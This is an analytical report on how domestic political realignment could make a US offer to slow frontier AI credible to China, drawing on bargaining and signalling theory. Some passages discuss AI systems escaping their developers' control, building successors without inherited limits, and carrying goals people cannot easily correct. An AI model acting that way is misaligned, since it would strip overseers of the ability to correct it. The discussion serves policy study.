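# How Shifts in Domestic Politics Could Make International Offers of AI Restraint Credible

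## What does it mean to offer AI restraint while staying in the race?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. In late 2026, most of the companies advancing it are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. A restraint offer is a proposal by one government to a rival government to slow or limit this work. The rival may suspect that the offer is insincere, or that the government cannot make its companies obey. A change in domestic politics could in principle weaken both suspicions. It would have to make the government less eager for the next advance and better able to control its companies, while leaving it able to resume racing if the rival did not follow.

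### The frontier and the states behind it

Companies advance the frontier largely by devoting computing power to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, divides a laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. Slowing down means cutting the share that goes to making models stronger. A frontier gain is one further improvement in the best systems, not the total value of having AI. A government can highly value the models its army and hospitals already use but care little whether the next one arrives this year or the year after.

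The companies have their own reasons to hurry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of them racing for market share and investors' money with few constraints. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen put 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, each more than most states spend on national security.

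Governments support AI companies without running them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had the words "Winning the Race" on its cover (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that the Defense Department has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also cites research showing that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably see a promise of restraint from Washington as empty if it did not also constrain the companies.

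Sources disagree about how much a lead in AI over a rival state would matter. The US National Security Strategy, as quoted by CSIS, says that AI "will decide the future of military power". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on a new scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. The most extreme lead would be what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, where one state can prevail across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can deliver this, since the leading state would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, but they add that rivals may act on the fear of it anyway. Lonergan and Jensen think that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and that a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to threaten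 that security.

A government loses little by giving up a frontier gain if a few months' lead decides nothing. But some analysts expect small leads to compound into large ones once AI speeds up AI research, and in that case it is hard to see any domestic coalition making the sacrifice look small. The American lead was short in mid-2026. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May a Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumed a gap of about seven months and warned that the incentive to sign an agreement may depend sensitively on its size. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI safety with China only because it was ahead.

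### Three kinds of restraint

A government that offers restraint might promise to limit the development of new models, to limit the deployment of finished ones, or not to use its AI against other states.

Limits on AI development restrict training, the computing process that produces a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a range from slowing new training runs to stopping them entirely. Pacing is at the mild end. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes it as companies continuing to train models but taking enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a stricter regime that would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute and gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.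 Under this regime, people could keep using existing models.

A government can limit deployment, meaning who may release or run a finished model, while still racing to develop new ones. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime for American models that Washington set up as part of its bid for technological dominance. Rivals would also find limits on deployment harder to police than limits on development. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, by Barnett's account, but it can run on a single cluster of only a few. The files for a top open model total about one terabyte, and nobody has a method for proving to another state that every copy has been deleted.

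A promise about using AI against other states concerns intentions. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first. They set aside the option of never building such systems, which would be a promise about development. The two kinds of promise can still affect each other. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that reassurance about use could give Chinese leaders more room for caution in what they build. Foreign policy writers also use "restraint" to mean a grand strategy of fewer military commitments abroad. Lonergan and Jensen favour restraint in that sense, but in the same essay they favour lighter regulation so that American technology companies can grow, which is nearly the opposite of slowing frontier AI development.

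The main concern here is restraint in development, because frontier gains come from training and a rival can hope to count large clusters of chips.

### Between racing on and dropping out

A government can make its restraint depend on its rival's conduct, or it can ignore that conduct, either by racing unconditionally or by withdrawing unilaterally. MacCarthy quotes an American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which would commit the US to racing unless China accepted permanent second place. Congress would be withdrawing unilaterally if it passed a law freezing the training of new models regardless of what China did.

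A leader that withdrew from the race would lose its lead eventually, but not at once. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements of the United States or China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing a report by Anthropic, argues that a single laboratory that stopped alone would likewise fall behind its competitors, without making the world much safer.

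Conditional restraint lies between the two and continues only while the rival reciprocates. Gan summarises one example, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier development in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In Gan's own model of such a pact, a government that catches the other advancing in secret resumes development when recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome in that model, so the two sides may not reach a pact even if one could work.

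A government can offer restraint and stay in the race by slowing down for a time while keeping its chips, its researchers and its freedom to speed up again. The assets that protect it against a cheating rival would also let it cheat, and no wording of the offer can fully remove this problem.

Actual proposals are less tidy than Plan A. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify the others (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. He wants American law to slow the companies and Washington to seek coordination with China while maintaining export controls. Some of that slowing could begin before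 Beijing had agreed to anything, because the American lead leaves room for it.

Others dispute that a cushion is necessary. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin flatly rejects the common belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed. A government can make a conditional offer without first settling who is right.

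### Bargaining at two tables

An offer of AI restraint has to be acceptable at home as well as abroad. In the standard account of this problem, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes each national leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. A move that makes sense at one table may be a mistake at the other.

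Putnam calls the bargaining between governments Level I and the approval at home Level II. Approval, or ratification, is any process, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse or carry out an agreement. A Senate vote is one example, but the process need not be democratic. In Japan in 1930, the military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. By the same reasoning, China has a Level II too, although outsiders see less of it.

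A government's win-set is the set of international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home if people could only accept or reject them. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets make an overlap more likely. A slowdown that Congress, the security agencies and the major donors would block is outside the American win-set, even if the president wants it. A new coalition could bring it inside. But that coalition might refuse to let China buy advanced chips, and a slowdown on those terms could fall outside the Chinese win-set.

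Putnam's opening case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to additional stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter committed to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction already wanted the step for domestic reasons but was too weak to get it through without foreign pressure. Putnam argues that the pressure would have failed without those factions, however well balanced the package of commitments was.

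The governments at Bonn also worried about whether Carter could keep his promise on the oil price. Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise they could keep, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep the promise but fails to win ratification. Outsiders cannot always tell the two apart, and a leader may pass off a deliberate breach as a defeat at home. With AI, unlike the oil price, a president could win every vote in Congress and still break the agreement because a private laboratory trained a forbidden model unnoticed.

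### The argument in four links

The argument for credible restraint through domestic change starts with a new governing coalition. Under it, the government values a gain in frontier AI less, or faces a greater political penalty at home for pursuing one, and it gains the power to bind its AI companies. The rival sees these changes and therefore believes the offer.

No source appears to make the whole argument, so this section assembles it from separate literatures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closest. It links expert statements, government action and public opinion to a growing perception that uncontrolled AI is harmful, and links that perception to more room for cooperation between states. A post on the blog Continuations predicts that a US–China slowdown would be popular in America, where opposition to data centres is one of the few things left and right share. Putnam connects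 what leaders can deliver at home to what others abroad believe about them. This report infers that a new coalition could gain new power over companies and thereby change what Beijing believes.

The argument could fail at the start because it requires a realignment, meaning a lasting change in which groups take which side. A governing coalition consists of the voters, interest groups, donors and officials whose support a government needs to hold power and pass laws, and bad polls alone don't realign it. Axios cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. The same article described rival political committees, aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI, spending millions on candidates. Discontent that never changes who wins office or who pays for campaigns would leave the coalition unchanged.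 Barnett points to another danger, that growing dependence on AI will make restraint look like a bigger sacrifice to the public.

Even if the coalition changes, the government may still want the next advance. Voters who dislike data centres may dislike losing to China more, and security officials may want a lead for reasons that elections don't affect. The new coalition has to lower the expected benefit of a frontier gain, or make pursuing one politically damaging enough to weigh against the strategic stakes. Whether it can depends on the payoffs of the race itself.

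A government that sincerely wants restraint may still lack governance capacity, meaning the legal power, information, staff and enforcement tools to make AI companies comply. Barnett's list of useful measures includes chip tracking, mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection, outside audits and resident inspectors like those nuclear regulators use. Legislators could pass a law but fail to provide staff for inspections, or companies could lobby successfully to remove most of its requirements. The government would then break a commitment to its rival that it had sincerely intended to keep, which is called involuntary defection. A state might also build capacity well before anyone proposes a treaty, for example by creating inspection powers to deal with cyberattacks.

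A government that offers restraint has the least control over whether its rival believes the offer. Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries expect the state to uphold, and they stress that a state's intentions can change with its personnel. A rival that trusts today's coalition may doubt the next one. It may also interpret caution as hostility. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This suggests how a call for slowing sounds in Beijing when it comes with measures to hold China back, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a formal proposal from the White House, because the ministry was answering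 an executive's blog post.

Moderate doubts about each step add up. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 24 percent chance. But a failed step would rule out only this route to a credible offer. A serious accident, for example, might frighten both governments into an agreement without a change of coalition in either country.

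## Why do rivals doubt offers of restraint?

A government that sincerely wants to slow frontier AI will say much the same things as one that hopes its rival will slow down alone, so the rival learns little from such statements. The rival cannot observe what the other government wants, sees only part of what the other country's laboratories can do, and has to guess how that government would behave if it pulled ahead.

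### Hidden intentions and hidden capabilities

The study of this problem grew out of *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars recur when they are so costly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) summarises one of his answers, which is that each side has private information about its strength or aims and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may get a better bargain by exaggerating its resolve, so its opponent discounts what it says, including its honest warnings.

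A state that offers restraint has an incentive to understate its ambitions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than threatening one. A rising power behaves well partly because others can still punish it, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do when they no longer can. Its threats, by contrast, become more believable as it grows stronger. Reassuring gestures also tend to make a state more vulnerable, so even sincere governments hesitate to offer them, and this hesitation makes it easier for insincere governments to pass as sincere. The rival also may not know which issue a gesture concerns.

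That last difficulty matters for restraint that comes from domestic politics. If Washington slowed its laboratories because voters were angry about data centres raising their electricity bills, Beijing would learn little about American intentions toward China. But Beijing might still believe in a limit on AI development, because it would only have to think that Washington no longer wants the next model badly enough to break the deal, not that Washington is friendly.

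Capabilities are hard to see too. A leader with a much stronger model in-house would give up less by pausing than its rival could tell. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be the ambiguous one before human-level AI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities or plans. But in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because outsiders can monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. Those signs would be better evidence that a project existed than of how well it was going.

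### A promise can fail with nothing hidden

Powell shows that two sides might fail to reach a deal even if each could read the other's mind, because neither can bind its future self. Suppose a weak state expects to be strong next year. To keep a stronger neighbour from attacking now, it has to promise that neighbour a good share of whatever they are disputing for years to come. But the neighbour knows that the weak state, once strong, could win back most of that share by force. The weak state can therefore credibly promise only what it could not later take by force. If that is less than the neighbour can secure by fighting today, the neighbour fights, even though a peaceful division would have left both better off.

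Whether the declining state prefers to fight depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ the expected rise in the weaker state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an expected rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

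Like war, racing is a costly way for a state to secure its position while it still can. Powell finds the same logic in models of coups and civil wars, so it is reasonable to extend it to an AI race. The problem is mild if AI improves gradually and spreads quickly between countries. It is severe if a lead of a few months could turn into a large military advantage within a year, because any promise made beforehand would have to hold after that shift in power.

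More openness would not solve this, because some pairs of governments would not accommodate each other even if they knew everything. Powell points out that Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and that this certainty made war more likely.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

States can make promises they don't intend to keep, so they try to make their promises believable through costly signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they break their word, or they can sink costs by spending money up front. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) separated when a state bears the cost from whether its later conduct affects that cost, which gives four kinds of signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown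 University, matched each kind to measures in AI policy. Patell and Guest asked which of them could show that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models (CSET) |
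| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities (CSET) |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification and accounting for chips in data centres (CSET) |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | AI chips housed in a country that could seize them (Patell and Guest) |

Patell and Guest test the four signals in a simple game. A state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

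Sunk costs are poor signals of restraint in this game. Both types of state want to avoid the war, but the aggressive one wants to avoid it more, because peace gives it the chance to dominate later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept, and the rival learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek adds that future payments can create another commitment problem, since a state may stop paying. If a government promised to fund inspectors for ten years, for example, its rival would have to trust it to include the money in each year's budget.

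Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain by breaking it. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would then both keep their word, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which type it faces.

With reducible costs, a state that breaks its word suffers a material loss rather than a loss of reputation. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its word. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Using chips as the assets partly avoids this problem, because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But nobody knows how many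 chips would be enough, and a state with overwhelming power might simply take them back.

In December 2017, Quek also tested the four types of signal on 1,707 American adults. He gave them a scenario in which one country threatens war over a piece of territory, and varied the type of signal and its cost. All four types made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This slightly favours the escrow idea, though Chinese officials judging a promise may reason differently from ordinary Americans judging a threat.

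### Would voters punish a broken promise?

A public promise ties a leader's hands only if someone will punish them for breaking it. Scholars call this punishment an audience cost, meaning the support or reputation a leader loses by going back on their word. The evidence that audience costs matter is mixed even for threats, which researchers have studied most. Quek cites survey experiments by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon in which tying hands made threats more credible, and reports that an elite sample responded much as the public did. He also cites research finding that audience costs matter in authoritarian states, so a Chinese promise might carry some too. But he also quotes Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

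Promises of restraint are probably harder to make credible than threats, because a leader who backs down from a threat looks weak, while one who breaks a promise to an adversary may look tough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a broken promise, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. They cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), set in East Asia, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But its title refers to international reputation costs, so it may not be good evidence about American voters. Other states punish a promise-breaker by treating it worse in later dealings, but a dominant state might not care.

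A change in the governing coalition might create a different penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. Voters who dislike the AI build-out for reasons such as jobs, electricity prices or fear of the technology could punish a president for resuming it, even if they didn't care about a promise to Beijing. No source here tests this idea, but it would avoid the main objection to audience costs because these voters would be defending their own interests rather than a foreign government's.

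Such a penalty would have to depend on China's behaviour. If it fell on a president who resumed racing after China cheated, the United States would lose its means of retaliation, and China would have less reason to comply. But the penalty would restrain nobody if a president could escape it just by accusing China of cheating. Voters would need to tell real violations from invented ones, relying mostly on information from the government that wanted to resume racing.

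### When the prize grows or the government changes

Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken all of these signals. They call the first the power shift problem. Suppose the United States puts $500 billion in escrow to back a promise of restraint, a sum whose loss would hurt any government today. It then develops AI that multiplies its economic output and gives it military dominance. The deposit is now small compared with national income, and the gain from breaking the promise is larger. Foreign disapproval also matters less, because other states have fewer ways to act on it. The rival can foresee this, so it discounts the promise from the start.

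Patell and Guest suggest two partial remedies. The deposit could grow with the American economy, or it could consist of something that powerful AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Both proposals are speculative, and Congress would probably not agree to send an artifact like the Declaration of Independence abroad.

The second is the type shift problem. Standard signalling models treat a state as restrained or aggressive throughout, but real governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds. A rival may also expect power to corrupt them. Suppose a restrained government has probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gains its decisive advantage, and the rival would lose *c* from a preventive war and *V* from being dominated. The rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination,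 a 21 percent chance that the government turns aggressive is enough to make the rival attack, even if it is certain the promise is sincere today.

A realignment is itself a type shift. It can make an offer of restraint more credible, because Beijing would have watched an American government go from wanting every frontier gain to being willing to forgo some. But Beijing would also have seen that American aims can change a lot, and so could change back. In the model, a realignment makes it more likely that the present government is restrained, but it may also raise the rival's estimate of *p*.

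Which effect is larger probably depends on how the change came about. If one accident turned the public against AI, a frightening report about Chinese progress might turn it back. Beijing would have more evidence that a coalition would last if it had formed over several elections, as unions, churches or donors changed sides one after another. Laws and election dates would matter too.

Domestic politics can also push a government towards breaking its word. In one of Powell's models, a faction in power starts a war because winning improves its chances of staying in office, even though both countries would avoid the war if each acted as a single unit. A party that expected an AI breakthrough to win it the next election would have a similar motive to end a pause.

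However, the rival may not need permanent assurance. Patell and Guest note that if it expects to catch up or gain some other advantage, the promise only has to last until then. They also think continuing diplomacy helps with type shifts, because regular meetings give each side fresh evidence of what the other wants.

### Removing the option altogether

A state could try to make the forbidden act impossible instead of unattractive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems cannot do certain things, such as design radically new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that they would refuse to do them even if their operators asked. A rival that fully believed such a guarantee would have no reason to worry about American intentions.

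Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to be sure that the systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the same limits, unless its developers found a way to pass the limits on to each new generation. Patell and Guest warn that passing on the limits could itself be dangerous, because it would mean building AI whose goals people could not easily correct.

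They also consider weapons with physical limits on their use, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. Checking a missile's location is much easier than checking whether its owner has really been attacked, so a geographical limit would be harder to fool than a general ban on striking first. It would reassure the rival only if most of the arsenal had such limits and the owner couldn't secretly remove them.

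### From using AI to developing it

Patell and Guest's results concern how a state would use powerful AI after building it, so they need some adjustment before they apply to an offer to slow development. The adjustments below are inferences from their model.

The type shift problem applies fully to a slowdown, since a new president could resume training as easily as misuse a finished system. It may even be harder to overcome. In Patell and Guest's game, a rival that distrusts the promise has to start a war, which is so bad an option that the rival will tolerate a good deal of doubt. A rival that distrusts a slowdown can keep racing, which is much less harmful to it than war, so it may want more confidence before it slows down. But it would also lose less by misplaced trust, provided it noticed the violation in time and could speed up again.

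The power shift problem is less severe if the rival can detect violations early. A government that secretly resumes training does not yet have the breakthrough, so others can still sanction it. Because the attempt may fail, the penalty has to outweigh only its expected value. If the rival notices nothing until the new system is finished, detection does not reduce the problem at all.

Sunk costs look more useful as signals than they do in Patell and Guest's game. Testing facilities cost a restrained state as much as an aggressive one, but a month without frontier training is a greater sacrifice for the government that wants the next model more. A real delay could therefore help a rival tell the two apart, as long as the rival could see it and no secret project continued elsewhere. A sincere government that delayed would also risk being overtaken, as Yoder describes.

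Giving up the ability to resume AI development is a poor fit for conditional restraint. If a government dismantled its chip factories and destroyed its largest data centres, nobody would doubt that it had stopped, but it could no longer threaten to resume if its rival cheated. Holding chips abroad is a better compromise, because chips are the main input to training and the owner keeps some use of them. However, a host country that can confiscate the chips can also take away the owner's means of responding to a violation, so the choice of host would be difficult to negotiate.

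### Is the race a trust dilemma?

How much proof a rival needs depends on what it would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so it has reason to cheat even a partner it trusts. In a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman claim that the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma.

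One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the premises of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On this argument, racing creates three dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack first. A rushed project would be more likely to lose control of its system, which would be catastrophic if the system could defeat the world's armies. The few people who commanded such a system could also overthrow their own country's institutions. A state that takes the premises seriously should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

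Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 to the racer and 0 to the other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They rely on verification because they concede that no realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake.

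But a state that expects a decisive advantage might defect anyway. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it builds. A believable Chinese promise would reverse that choice if it brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

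The objection is stronger against governments that want more than survival. If a government valued dominance for its own sake, or thought the risk of losing control was negligible, its payoff from racing alone might be 12 instead of 2. It would then break any agreement it could. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of government they face, and American rhetoric adds to their doubt. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which a Chinese planner could reasonably read as a plan to defect.

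Fearon disputes the premise of decisive advantage in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, with a plan it could not test beforehand. The defender could use decoys or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep providing this security even after AI becomes very advanced.

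If Fearon is right to doubt that AI will give either side a decisive advantage, and both governments believe him, they will be much less tempted to cheat. But that does not settle whether they face a trust dilemma, because Katzke and Futerman derive much of the danger of racing from the expectation of such an advantage. Without that expectation, a rival has less reason to launch a preventive attack, and each government has less to gain from mutual restraint. Leaders also act on their own beliefs about AI, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume, so Washington could accept Fearon's argument and still fail to reassure a Chinese leadership that did not.

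## How can a new coalition change what a government gains from racing?

A government that has agreed to slow down is likely to keep its word if it would gain little by racing alone, or if doing so would hurt it badly at home. Politicians have to judge how large the gain would be, and they listen to some groups more than others, though strategists often treat the gain as a fact about a country's position in the world. A new governing coalition could therefore give a government different reasons to race even if its rival and its technology stayed the same.

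### Whose interests become the national interest?

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), explains foreign policy by starting with groups in society. People turn to the state for things they cannot easily get by themselves, and every government represents some people more fully than others. Moravcsik describes the state as "constantly subject to capture and recapture" by coalitions, and the groups with the most influence over it shape how it ranks possible outcomes abroad. He calls the theory liberal but applies it to dictatorships as well as democracies. On this view, no country has a fixed national interest in leading the world in AI.

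Moravcsik distinguishes a state's preferences, meaning how it ranks final outcomes, from the strategies it adopts in response to other states. A country that increases military spending because its neighbour is arming has changed its strategy, but if it does so because a new ruling elite wants more territory, its preferences have changed. An American government that slowed its AI laboratories when China did, and sped them up again when China cheated, would have changed only its strategy. A realignment could change the government's preferences by making it care less about being ahead.

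Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power between states, doubt that such changes matter much. Moravcsik quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz's objection that "results achieved seldom correspond to the intentions of actors". A government that dislikes racing may still race because it is afraid to stop.

The number of supporters a leader needs may matter too. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, call the people with a say in choosing the leader the selectorate. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. Leaders can provide private goods, which go only to their supporters, or public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give every citizen a benefit worth $20. A leader who needs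 only 10 supporters can pay them $100 each, which they will prefer. If the leader needs more than 50, each would get less than $20, so they will prefer the public good.

Racing can provide both public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of national defence, which protects everyone but also enriches contractors, especially when governments hand contracts to cronies. A frontier AI programme might make the whole country safer, but the gains from contracts and higher share prices would go to far fewer people. A leader who depended on those people would have a reason to race even if the country as a whole gained nothing.

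A broad coalition would not necessarily favour restraint. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argued in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999) that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war than autocrats do, because leaders with large winning coalitions need successful policies to stay in power. If most voters saw AI as a contest that the country had to win, a president who needed their votes might race harder. The 2002 model also assumes that everyone in the selectorate has the same tastes. A realignment in the United States would change the number of supporters the president needed less than it would change who they were and what they wanted, so Moravcsik's theory fits it better.

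### What two coalitions would want

A coalition of AI companies, investors and defence hawks has reasons to value advances in frontier AI. The company with the best model can attract customers and capital. Investors have put money into chips and data centres that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing. Hawks want a military advantage. A government that relied on these groups would hear much more about the dangers of delay than about the dangers of going too fast.

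If a government relied more on parents, workers who fear for their jobs, people who live near data centres and people worried about a catastrophe, it would hear more complaints about AI, but many of them would not be about training stronger models. Workers may mind how employers use AI, and parents may mind what chatbots say to their children. The government could respond to both with rules on deployment while the country's laboratories kept training stronger models. Opposition to data centres affects training more directly, though a company might be able to build somewhere else. People who fear a catastrophe are the most likely to object to the next model itself.

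These inferences from what each group has at stake suggest that a coalition could be hostile to AI in general and still put little political pressure on the government to slow frontier development. To make restraint attractive, its members would have to connect their grievances to the training of new models or agree to support one another's demands.

Moravcsik assumes that people on average defend what they have more strongly than they pursue new gains. This may give workers who want to protect existing jobs an advantage over consumers who might enjoy a better model. But it may also help AI companies, which have vast investments to defend.

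### How much is the next model worth?

Anthropic's *2028* makes one of the strongest cases for placing a high value on frontier gains. It argues that a state could put a model to military use within weeks of the model reaching a new level of skill at autonomous targeting or finding software flaws. The paper's example is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which was given to selected partners in April 2026 and can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it.

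Anthropic also expects any lead to grow. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI models increasingly help build their successors. Better AI could then speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models might secure a 12-to-24-month lead. It adds that a close race would pressure companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions, so a large lead could also make AI safer.

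*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the fear of falling behind by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. If ψ is above zero, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances, even though its own systems are no worse. In the model, both countries cut safety to the minimum because the threat of domination is more immediate than the danger of losing control of AI. In Moravcsik's terms, ψ would depend partly on who governs, since some coalitions would mind a rival's progress more than others.

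Anthropic sells frontier models and wants to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Its reasoning may still be right, and the Firefox example is hard to dismiss. But *2028* also gives a reason to worry less about the next model. It treats the spread of AI through a country's economy and government as a separate front in the competition. It ranks model intelligence as more important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely.

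Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI short of superintelligence spread gradually, as industrial technologies did, a state could stay competitive without leading its development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. Rendall et al. do not rule out that AI could instead improve itself so fast that one state gained a decisive lead.

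They disagree about the marginal value of a frontier gain, which can be small even if the total value of AI is huge. Under a limit on training, a government could keep spreading its existing systems through factories, schools and ministries. It would give up only the benefit of having the next model sooner, including any advantage over its rival in the meantime. This reasoning fails if Anthropic is right that leads compound, because each gain would then also speed up later ones.

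### Companies and the story of a race

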